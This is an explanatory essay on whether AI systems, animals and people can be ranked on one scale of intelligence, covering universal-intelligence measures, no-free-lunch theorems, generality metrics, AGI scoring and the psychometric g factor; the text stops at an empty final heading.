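# Can AI systems be ranked on a single scale of general capability, or are they better described as tools?

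## What it means to put minds and machines on one scale

People often describe one artificial intelligence (AI) system as smarter than another, or describe AI in general as approaching, matching or passing human intelligence. These comparisons place machines, animals and people on a single scale of intelligence. Some critics doubt that such a scale exists. They argue that an AI system does some things very well and others badly, and that reducing this to one number requires a more or less arbitrary choice of what to count. Other critics dislike the comparison with minds altogether and prefer to call AI systems tools.

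The debate is about capability, which means what a system can do under favourable conditions. Performance is what it did on one occasion, and it can fall short of capability for reasons such as a badly worded question or too little time. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Evidence alone won't settle the debate, because people who agree on every score can still disagree about the ranking if they mean different things by a scale.

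### Three ways of describing an AI system

The single-scale view holds that people can rank systems, at least roughly, from less to more generally capable. I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave an early and influential statement of it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected the resulting "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "superintelligence" as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. He left open what it would run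 on and whether it would be conscious.

Later writers added the lower steps. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) lay out the usual sequence in order to criticise it. Narrow AI handles a fixed set of tasks in one domain. Human-level AI, which many writers equate with "artificial general intelligence", handles about the same range of tasks as people, and superintelligence exceeds people at practically all of them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book they quote, expected narrow AI to become less narrow as engineers combined more methods. Bostrom's 2014 book, which they also quote, describes machines rising from far below the human baseline to parity with one person, then with all of humanity together, and then beyond. Breadth counts for a lot in this sequence, so a chess program that beats every living player still ranks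 below humans because it can do nothing else.

On the profile view, capability has several dimensions, and any single ranking is arbitrary. Each system has a capability profile, a list of its levels of ability task by task. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gave an early version of this view for a popular audience. He asked readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and found no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a pocket calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, and deny only that anyone can non-arbitrarily weigh all the possible goals and environments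 against each other.

The tool view holds that an AI system is best modelled as an artefact that performs given tasks for its users. Someone choosing between a drill and a dishwasher asks what job needs doing, not which is more capable overall. Writers use "tool" in several senses, some about how a system works and some about who controls it, but calling a system a tool in any of these senses doesn't settle whether it can be ranked. Lorries are tools, and buyers routinely rank them by payload. A very uneven profile doesn't make something a tool either, since Kelly's squirrel has one and is not a tool.

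### Claims that people run together

Someone who says that machines are climbing the scale of intelligence may mean only that the systems can be ranked, or may also mean that one underlying ability causes the ranking. The first claim can be true without the second. New cars tend to beat old cars on safety, fuel use and comfort, so cars can be roughly ranked, but no single property causes all three improvements. Manufacturers got better at many things over the same years. AI systems might be rankable for a similar reason, since a developer with more money can buy more data, more computation and more staff at once.

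Putting minds and machines on one scale also assumes that machines and organisms can be ranked together. AI models could be ranked among themselves, and so could people, without there being a common ranking for both. Critics, for example, rank wines and rank cheeses, but those rankings don't show whether a cheddar is better than a claret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, assumes a common scale in *My Childhood Role Model*. His diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on one axis, which continues to the right towards imagined machine minds.

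Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Test scores can show whether AI systems fall into an order. To show that one ability causes that order, researchers would have to rule out other explanations, such as bigger budgets. Putting organisms in the same order would require tasks that test machines and animals fairly, and such tasks are hard to find.

Agency is also separate from capability. An agent chooses and carries out sequences of actions towards a goal. A self-driving car does this whenever it drives across a city, yet, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, it could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in full view of its cameras. A system that answered hard questions in every science, but only when asked, would be far more capable and much less of an agent. Good seems to have seen the difference. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist quotes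 Good's claim that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later quotations drop that condition. Docility isn't a level of intelligence, so Good had to assume it separately.

### Kinds of order

A total order ranks any two items against each other, ties aside, and does so consistently. Height gives a total order of people, so if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. A partial order is also consistent but leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a buyer wants a flat that is large and cheap. A flat that is both larger and cheaper than another is the better buy, but the buyer cannot rank a large expensive flat against a small cheap one without deciding what an extra room is worth.

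One item dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The flat that is better on both counts therefore dominates the other. Here are three invented AI systems with scores out of 100 on three tasks.

| System | Programming | Translation | Medical questions | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 40 | 60 | 65 |

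A scores higher than B on all three tasks, so it ranks above B however the tasks are weighted. C programs better than A but does worse on the other two tasks, so either can correctly rank higher, depending on the weights. With equal weights, A wins by 80 to 65. But a software company might give programming a weight of 0.90 and the other tasks 0.05 each, and then C wins by 90.5 to 88.5.

C overtakes A only when programming counts for more than five sixths of the total weight, if translation and medical questions share the rest equally. A defender of the single scale can fairly reply that no sensible measure of *general* capability would weight one skill so heavily. Bostrom argues this way in his 2014 book when he places the AI of the time below humans on "any reasonable metric" of general ability. The reply works as long as people agree on which metrics are reasonable, and it works best when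 the gap between the systems or minds being compared is large.

Dominance also shows where Kelly overreaches. Good's machine surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, and Bostrom's superintelligence does so in practically all of them. These definitions describe dominance or something close to it, so they make sense even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions and no agreed weights. Bostrom used uneven profiles to rule candidates out. He refused to call companies and the scientific community superintelligences, even though they do things no individual can, partly because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's CITP, called his case against superhuman AI unconvincing, and dominance is one good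 reason to find it so. Kelly also argues that all engineering involves trade-offs, so no one machine will do everything better than people do. That is a forecast about what engineers can build, and counting dimensions doesn't settle whether it is right.

### Kinds of scale

Even a perfect ranking gives little information about how far apart the ranked items are. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like finishing places in a race, where the winner may be ahead by a second or an hour. An interval scale also has equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as between 20 and 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

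Writers on AI move between these with little warning. Yudkowsky says that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny beside the distance from the village idiot to a chimpanzee, and *Plenty of Room Above Us* makes a similar comparison with a mouse. Claims about distances need an interval scale. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram in 2006, saying that Einstein should be far off to the right. Neither man disputed the order, but they disagreed about the spacing and had no agreed unit with which to settle it. Yudkowsky does offer a rough unit, distance "in the space of brain designs", but it measures how much two brains differ in structure, and a small change in structure might make a large difference to what a mind can do.

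Kurzweil's forecasts require a still stronger scale, one with meaningful ratios. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his prediction of a time when each year's new computing capacity is "a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence" of today. Computing capacity has a ratio scale, since engineers count operations per second from zero, but that doesn't mean intelligence has one. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity. On his account, exponential growth in inputs raises AI one level at a time, and whether that counts as explosive progress depends on how much capability each level adds.

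Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence presupposes an ordering on the vertical axis. It also presupposes that the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful. Replacing every score with its logarithm preserves each system's rank but turns the exponential curve into a straight line. If a scale only ranks systems, there is therefore no fact about whether progress is speeding up.

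The averages in the table have a related weakness, because they treat a point in programming as equal to a point in translation. C fails 5 programming tasks in a hundred and A fails 10, so a customer who counts failures could call C twice as reliable, although their scores differ by only five points. Stretching a column's scores in this way, without changing their order, can change which of A and C has the higher average, but it can never put B's average above A's.

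### Intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces much of the disagreement to two conceptions of intelligence that researchers seldom state openly. Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is one universal capacity, while intelligence pluralism is the view that it is many capacities, each tied to a context. The paper breaks realism into three claims, and pluralists deny all three.

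| Subject of the claim | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What exists (ontological) | A single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system | Intelligence consists of several processes with no common measure |
| What science can find out (epistemological) | Scientists can discover the universal process | Scientists can understand each process only within its own ecological and evolutionary context |
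| How to compare systems (methodological) | Researchers can rank systems by how well they approximate the process | Comparing the "intelligence" of different systems is impossible or meaningless |

Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This method suits a landscape without features, but in a forest it would do badly and landmarks would work better. A pluralist takes this as evidence that no method of navigation is best everywhere. The realist replies that ants and people both approximate a solution to one abstract problem, planning a good path under uncertainty. The pluralist answers that "path planning" is a label an outside analyst puts on two different activities, and that the ant and the human never faced the same problem.

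The pluralist's objection goes deeper than the profile view. Someone who holds the profile view can accept every column in the table of A, B and C and object only to the weights, while the pluralist objects to the columns themselves. If two systems never really perform the same task, even A's clean win over B shows little. This objection has force for an ant and a human, but it looks much weaker for two language models that sit the same programming test, where the code either runs or doesn't. The pluralist in Oldenburg and colleagues' paper asks whether a model that produces correct sums is "doing arithmetic" in the human sense. That is a fair question about minds, but a user who needs the sum can ignore it.

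Pluralism also has a drawback, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that lets a species survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents or how efficient it is in its environment. As for realism, they note that a single best way of turning computation into results would not put all systems in one line, since different systems might be best under different limits on resources. A realist could therefore settle for a partial order.

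Oldenburg and colleagues present the realist and pluralist conceptions of intelligence as ends of a spectrum. A researcher in the middle may believe that one process underlies all intelligence but still test systems domain by domain, because no universal measure is workable yet. Benchmarks that score subjects separately and then add the scores into an overall ranking also fall in between. Realists interpret the steady improvement of larger models as convergence on a general capacity, while pluralists think engineers are getting better at tests that people wrote. Oldenburg and colleagues think more data won't resolve such disagreements. That seems right about the word "intelligence" but too pessimistic about the rest, because both camps can use ordinary statistics to check whether systems that do well on one test also do well on others.

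Forecasts of catastrophic risk depend on whether a single scale can measure general capability. If one number tracks ability in every field, a forecaster can project its growth and expect skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design to arrive at about the same time. If abilities develop separately, each dangerous one needs its own test, and a system that fails at easy tasks may still be dangerously good at a hard one. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion can also hold when abilities are uneven, because it needs a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine might be poor at much else. Oldenburg and colleagues find that realists worry most about superintelligent agents pursuing goals across every domain, while pluralists worry about separate harms in particular settings. The realists' worry also depends on an assumption about agency, since ranking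 high on a capability scale doesn't by itself give a system goals to pursue.

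## Definitions of intelligence meant to apply to any system

Placing machines, animals and people on one scale requires a definition of intelligence that isn't tied to one species or one set of tests. Several researchers have proposed one, and most of their definitions equate intelligence with doing well at many tasks. Each definition therefore has to specify which tasks count and how much, the same choice that determined whether A or C ranked higher in the invented example above.

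### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They distilled earlier definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one sentence, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

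Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that sets the probability of each observation and reward after each action. Rewards are numbers that measure how well the agent is doing, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and Legg and Hutter require that the total never exceed 1. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that meet this limit. Σ means adding up the results, and the sum, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

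The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. The weights have to be unequal, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. An intelligent agent should, on average, do better by making the simple guess.

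The formula gives every agent a single number. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one with a small weight. It ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because that program picks up simple regularities in almost any environment. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given these weights, and no computer can run it. Legg and Hutter say they don't know where humans would rank, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might come close.

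The definition also builds in agency, because it scores systems by the reward they collect through their actions. A translation program that ignores rewards therefore scores badly, however well it translates. So Υ isn't a neutral measure of capability for anyone who wants to keep capability and agency separate.

### How far the ranking depends on the weights

K is the length of a program, so it depends on the programming language or, formally, on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose only two environments matter and their complexities are 1 and 3 bits, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Agent P earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the second, and agent Q does the opposite, so P scores 0.5 and Q scores 0.125. On another reference machine, the first environment might take 3 bits and the second 1, which would swap the two scores although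 neither agent has changed.

A theorem limits how much K can change with the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator. But each extra bit in K halves the weight, so a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, a 31-digit number. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the machine.

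Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on how environments are weighted, even when every environment must have some positive weight. They take AIXI, built for one such weighting, and construct an environment that gives no reward for ever after AIXI's first action and the maximum reward for ever after any other. If this environment gets 99% of the weight and the remaining 1% is distributed as before, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. A similar construction can bring the score of any computable agent, including one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as they like. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

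They also rule out ranking systems by dominance, which settled the order of A and B above and would hold whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments no agent dominates another, because some environment always rewards what the weaker agent does and punishes what its rival does. A superintelligence could therefore outdo people at everything they care about, but not in every environment a computer could simulate.

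Defenders of the measure have several replies, the most obvious being that the bad weightings are contrived. Legg and Hutter expected that for highly intelligent machines a switch between two *simple* reference machines would make little difference. Leike and Hutter agree that their own constructions are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to admit only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but the standard must still be chosen, and the restriction may not exclude much. For example, one of the bad machines makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy unless AIXI expects that policy to earn almost nothing. If "almost nothing" means a thousandth of the maximum,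 this machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the good one.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a more modest repair, a "symmetric" weighting under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. This gives the scale a sensible midpoint but does not determine how the agents above it are ranked.

The most promising reply is to give up universality and choose weights that match the world in which the systems will act. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a step toward this. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights. They would then have to rest on evidence about the world. Some compromise of this kind is necessary in practice anyway, because no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal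 Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a usable test from the definition "is not straightforward".

### No free lunch

Some critics think the "no free lunch" theorems make general intelligence mathematically impossible. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, summarizes the theorems as saying that all algorithms perform equally well on average if all problems are equally likely.

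Suppose a program is given the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the fourth. If every sequence of four binary digits is equally likely, 1111 is exactly as likely as 1110, so the program will be right half the time whatever it predicts. The same is true for any other beginning. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes more generally that no program that learns to classify things can beat random guessing when its results are averaged over all possible distributions of the data.

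Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all optimisation algorithms have the same average performance over a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. Optimisation is the search for the input with the best output, and a set is "closed under permutation" if shuffling a function's outputs among its inputs always produces another function in the set. For example, a map might give the height of the ground at every point. A closed set that contains this map also contains every map made by rearranging the same heights, including maps with summits next to pits at sea level. Walking uphill is a good way to find high ground on the real map, but it is no better than wandering on a typical scrambled one.

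This theorem implies that there is no general intelligence only if the world is like a uniform draw from such a set. It isn't, since nearby places tend to have similar heights and tomorrow tends to resemble today. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problem classes people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's condition. A weighted version of the theorem, for problems that aren't all equally likely, doesn't help the critics much. According to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), it requires a function and all its scrambled versions to have the same probability, and a distribution picked at random would almost never have this property. Wolpert himself writes that the theorems are not an argument for assuming a uniform distribution. They also don't undermine Legg and Hutter's measure, because its weights are far from uniform.

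Wolpert stresses that without some assumption about how algorithms and problems fit together, nobody can justify even cross-validation, the routine practice of testing a model on data held back from its training. As Leike and Hutter also conclude, no system is better than another in the abstract, but systems could still be ranked relative to a particular world.

The theorem is relevant to a public dispute between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In December 2025, LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS". Hassabis replied publicly and, as The Decoder reported, distinguished general intelligence from universal intelligence. Given that distinction, an objection to universal intelligence does not rule out general intelligence, because a system can handle an enormous range of real problems and still fail on scrambled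 ones.

LeCun's side also proposes a goal for AI development. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, ask whether humans are truly general and urge developers to aim for specialised systems. Yet the target they define is intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people cannot. Such a system would satisfy most definitions of superintelligence. The two sides seem to disagree less about what machines could eventually do than about how to build them and what to call the result.

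### Learning, capability and generality

According to Oldenburg and colleagues, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than by its score on particular tasks. If two programs play a new game equally well after ten practice games for one and ten million for the other, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to test this efficiency.

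Legg and Hutter's definition partly agrees with Chollet's, since a slow learner loses reward while it learns. But they don't count efficient use of computation as part of intelligence. They argue that if a rat had human-level abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. How efficiently a system learns may also be a poor guide to how useful it is now. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that models with higher ARC scores didn't reliably do better on LMArena, which measures people's preferences between models. That doesn't refute Chollet's definition, but someone who needs to know what a system can do now has to measure its skills directly.

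Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, split "general intelligence" into two quantities. They first arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and write ψ(h) for the share of tasks at that difficulty that a system solves. Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality depends on how a system's successes are distributed across levels of difficulty. A second quantity, M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, grows when a system succeeds at hard tasks while failing easy ones. The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. Three invented systems, on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10, show how this works.

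| System | Results | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Y | Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Z | Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

All three have the same capability, but only X is predictable. Anyone who knows X's capability knows which tasks it will solve.

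Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if two systems both have maximum generality, the more capable one solves everything the other solves. Fully general systems can therefore be ranked on a single scale of capability, but the further systems fall short of full generality, the less we can learn about them from a single number. Real test-takers are not fully general. When 496 people solved maze puzzles, about 13% failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones, and capability and generality had almost no correlation (0.03). On letter-series puzzles like those in intelligence tests, a simple program that looked for arithmetic patterns had higher capability than one of the human participants but lower generality, because it missed easy series with other patterns.

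The method still requires someone to define how difficult each task is, and that choice can change which program ranks first. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to 419 programs that classify iris flowers by their measurements. When they counted a flower as hard if the flowers with the most similar measurements belonged to other species, the most capable program was a neural network. When they measured difficulty by the number of yes-or-no questions needed to classify the flower, a much simpler statistical method came first. Legg and Hutter's formula depends on the choice of reference machine in a similar way, although researchers can at least study difficulty for a given set of tasks.

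Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence, a notion they consider too unstable to be useful. However, their version of the spread measures how widely the difficulties of solved tasks vary around their average, so a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 oddly counts as less general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 5. The 2021 formula avoids this because it gives both systems a spread of zero.

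A single axis of difficulty can also hide why a task is hard. ADeLe, the method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, rates each task on many separate demands and profiles the level of each demand that a system can handle. A question about tax law may demand a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, while a logic puzzle demands the reverse. A model that fails the first and solves the second probably lacks knowledge. These ratings can rank systems on each demand, but an overall ranking still requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

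### Human abilities as the yardstick

Another approach uses human ability as the standard instead of looking for a neutral one. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. The abilities come from a leading theory of human cognition, which is based on a century of statistical work on human tests. Their scores for two OpenAI models follow.

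| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability and higher on some, so the order of the two doesn't depend on the weights. The totals do, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. The maximum of 10 also means that extra ability stops counting once a system reaches the level of an educated adult. The scale therefore measures how much of the human range a system covers, and it can't distinguish a good mathematician from a superhuman one.

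Legg and Hutter raised an older worry about using human tests at all, which is that the tests assume the test-taker isn't just a collection of routines for typical test questions. That is safe to assume about a person, but a program could consist of little else and score respectably while being almost useless outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this danger by specifying abilities rather than a fixed set of questions, so examiners can keep using new questions.

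The averaging method matters as much as the weights. Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores (each as a share of its maximum) and takes the tenth root, penalizes weakness much more. Both models have a zero for long-term memory storage, so both would get an overall score of zero, erasing the large difference between them. An invented system with 5 points in every row would score 50 under either method, while GPT-5 would score 57 on the ordinary average and 0 on the geometric one.

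The geometric mean makes sense if a task needs every ability at once, but it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 scored one point for memory storage, its ordinary total would rise from 57 to 58, while its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 49. Even a tenth of a point would raise the geometric mean to about 39, so the result would depend heavily on whether examiners scored a very poor ability as zero or slightly above zero.

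A system that scores zero on an ability may still succeed at some tasks that seem to need it. For example, a model that can't store new memories can keep notes in a file and reread them. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately disregard such workarounds because they want to know whether a system has the abilities that people have. But anyone measuring what the system can get done has to let it use the notes.

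## What a general factor of intelligence is, and what it does not prove

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from a theory of human cognition that grew out of the robust finding that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold: scores on different tests all correlate positively across the people tested. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. Many researchers explain the positive manifold by a general factor of intelligence, or g. If g is a real ability, then humans, at least, differ along a single scale.

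### Spearman's schoolchildren

The British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904. He tested 123 people, most of them children at a village school in Berkshire and at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. He measured how finely they could distinguish pitches, weights and shades of light, and compared the results with exam marks and teachers' opinions. In the village, he also asked the oldest child to rank her schoolmates by common sense.

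Spearman's main table covers six subjects at the preparatory school: classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling pitches apart. All the correlations are positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Even pitch and classics correlated at 0.66, although that figure comes from only 22 boys. The correlations also formed a pattern, with classics correlating most strongly with the other subjects and French next. He concluded that every subject drew to a different degree on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but wanted far more evidence before accepting this as a general principle.

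### The factor model

Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, writes Spearman's theory in modern notation, which for one person comes to:

X_i = w_i × G + ε_i

X_i is the person's score on test i, and G is their level of the general factor. Both are scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The loading, w_i, is how strongly the test depends on G. Everything else goes into ε_i, including luck and any skill that only this test needs. The model assumes that these leftovers don't correlate with G or with each other, so two tests correlate only because both depend on G:

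r_ij = w_i × w_j

For instance, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.72. The model also makes the testable prediction that, for any four tests, r_12 × r_34, r_13 × r_24 and r_14 × r_23 should be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. In Spearman's table, classics, French, English and mathematics give 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close.

Spearman took this kind of agreement as proof of a general factor. Shalizi calls the inference fallacious, because other causes can produce the same pattern. Results from larger sets of tests later departed from the equations by more than chance could explain, and psychologists responded by adding more factors. The usual modern hierarchy places g above broad abilities, such as on-the-spot reasoning and acquired knowledge, and places those above narrow skills.

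Researchers often use the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, as a stand-in for g. Every set of scores has one, even a random set, because it involves no theory about where the scores came from. The factor model, by contrast, is a hypothesis about an unseen variable, so it can be wrong.

Suppose four tests, each with a variance of 1, all correlate with each other at 0.6. Their total variance is 4. The first component gives the tests equal weights, and since the squared weights must add up to 1, each weight is 1/2. The tests' own variances contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the variance of the weighted sum, and the correlations of each test with the other three add 12 × 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.8. Their sum, 2.8, is called the first eigenvalue, and it is 70% of the total variance.

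In the factor model, the same correlations imply that every test has a loading of √0.6, or about 0.77, and that G accounts for 60% of the variance. The component's share is higher because it includes some of the variance specific to each test. That share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that correlate at 0.6 give 64%, and even four uncorrelated tests give 25%.

A large first factor therefore adds little to the finding that the tests correlate. Shalizi's polemical essay *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) explains that positive correlations guarantee a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. When he generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average.

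### Thomson's alternative

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to imitate Spearman's results. Each die represented a small factor that affected some tests, and a test's score was the total shown by its dice, so tests correlated if they shared dice. Thomson designed ten tests using 145 dice, each counting towards at most five tests. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor, although Thomson had built them without one. He estimated that it would take over a thousand test-takers to distinguish his correlations from those a real general factor would produce. He added that general ability might still exist, since he had shown only that Spearman's calculations couldn't determine whether it did.

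Thomson had arranged the dice by hand, so a critic could object that such an arrangement was unlikely to occur naturally. In his later sampling model, each test draws at random on a large pool of independent elements, which might be inherited traits, pieces of knowledge or habits of thought. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that if two tests draw on proportions p_1 and p_2 of the pool, their expected correlation is √(p_1 × p_2).

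Suppose the pool has 1,000 elements and each test uses a random 600 of them. Any two tests will then share 360 elements on average. If a score is the sum of its elements, and all elements vary equally, the correlation is 360/600 = 0.6. Four such tests should give the same correlations as in the worked example, the same eigenvalue of 2.8 and the same 70%. Yet there is no single ability behind them, because a person who is strong in one element is no more likely to be strong in another. The tests don't need a shared core either. With ten tests, only about six of the 1,000 elements would be in all of them, and the expected correlations would still be 0.6.

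Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check that one factor was enough. Over a thousand runs, the average share was 29%.

Tredoux objects that Thomson only divided general ability into pieces, because his model requires every element to be able to help with any test, which makes each one a small general ability. He has a point, since in the example a person's total over all 1,000 elements would correlate at 0.77 with each test, which equals g's loading in the factor model. But the total does not cause the test scores. Strengthening one element would improve only the tests that use it, whereas raising a real g would improve them all.

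Thomson's sampling model also produces too clean a general factor, as Shalizi, who prefers it to g, admits. His simulated scores passed the single-factor check, which real intelligence tests fail. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the model and, according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, extended it to several factors.

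### Mutualism and process overlap

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities that start out independent help each other grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, and reading teaches the child more words.

A simplified version shows how this produces correlations. Suppose two skills have independent, equally variable starting levels, and each skill's final level is its starting level plus a third of the other's final level. The final levels then correlate at 0.6. With four skills, each needs to gain only about 18% of the final level of each of the other three for all the correlations to be 0.6. The first component then again captures 70% of the variance.

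Process overlap theory, published by Kovacs and Conway in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. A word puzzle and a spatial puzzle need different specialised skills, but both require people to keep a goal in mind and ignore distractions. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, which favours the theory, explains that tests draw on such general processes more often than on specialised ones. Thomson's elements, by contrast, were all equally likely to be used. On this theory, g is a by-product of different tests using some of the same processes. The dispute with believers in g is narrower here, since both sides accept that some processes matter for almost every test but disagree about whether one ability lies behind them.

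### Telling the explanations apart

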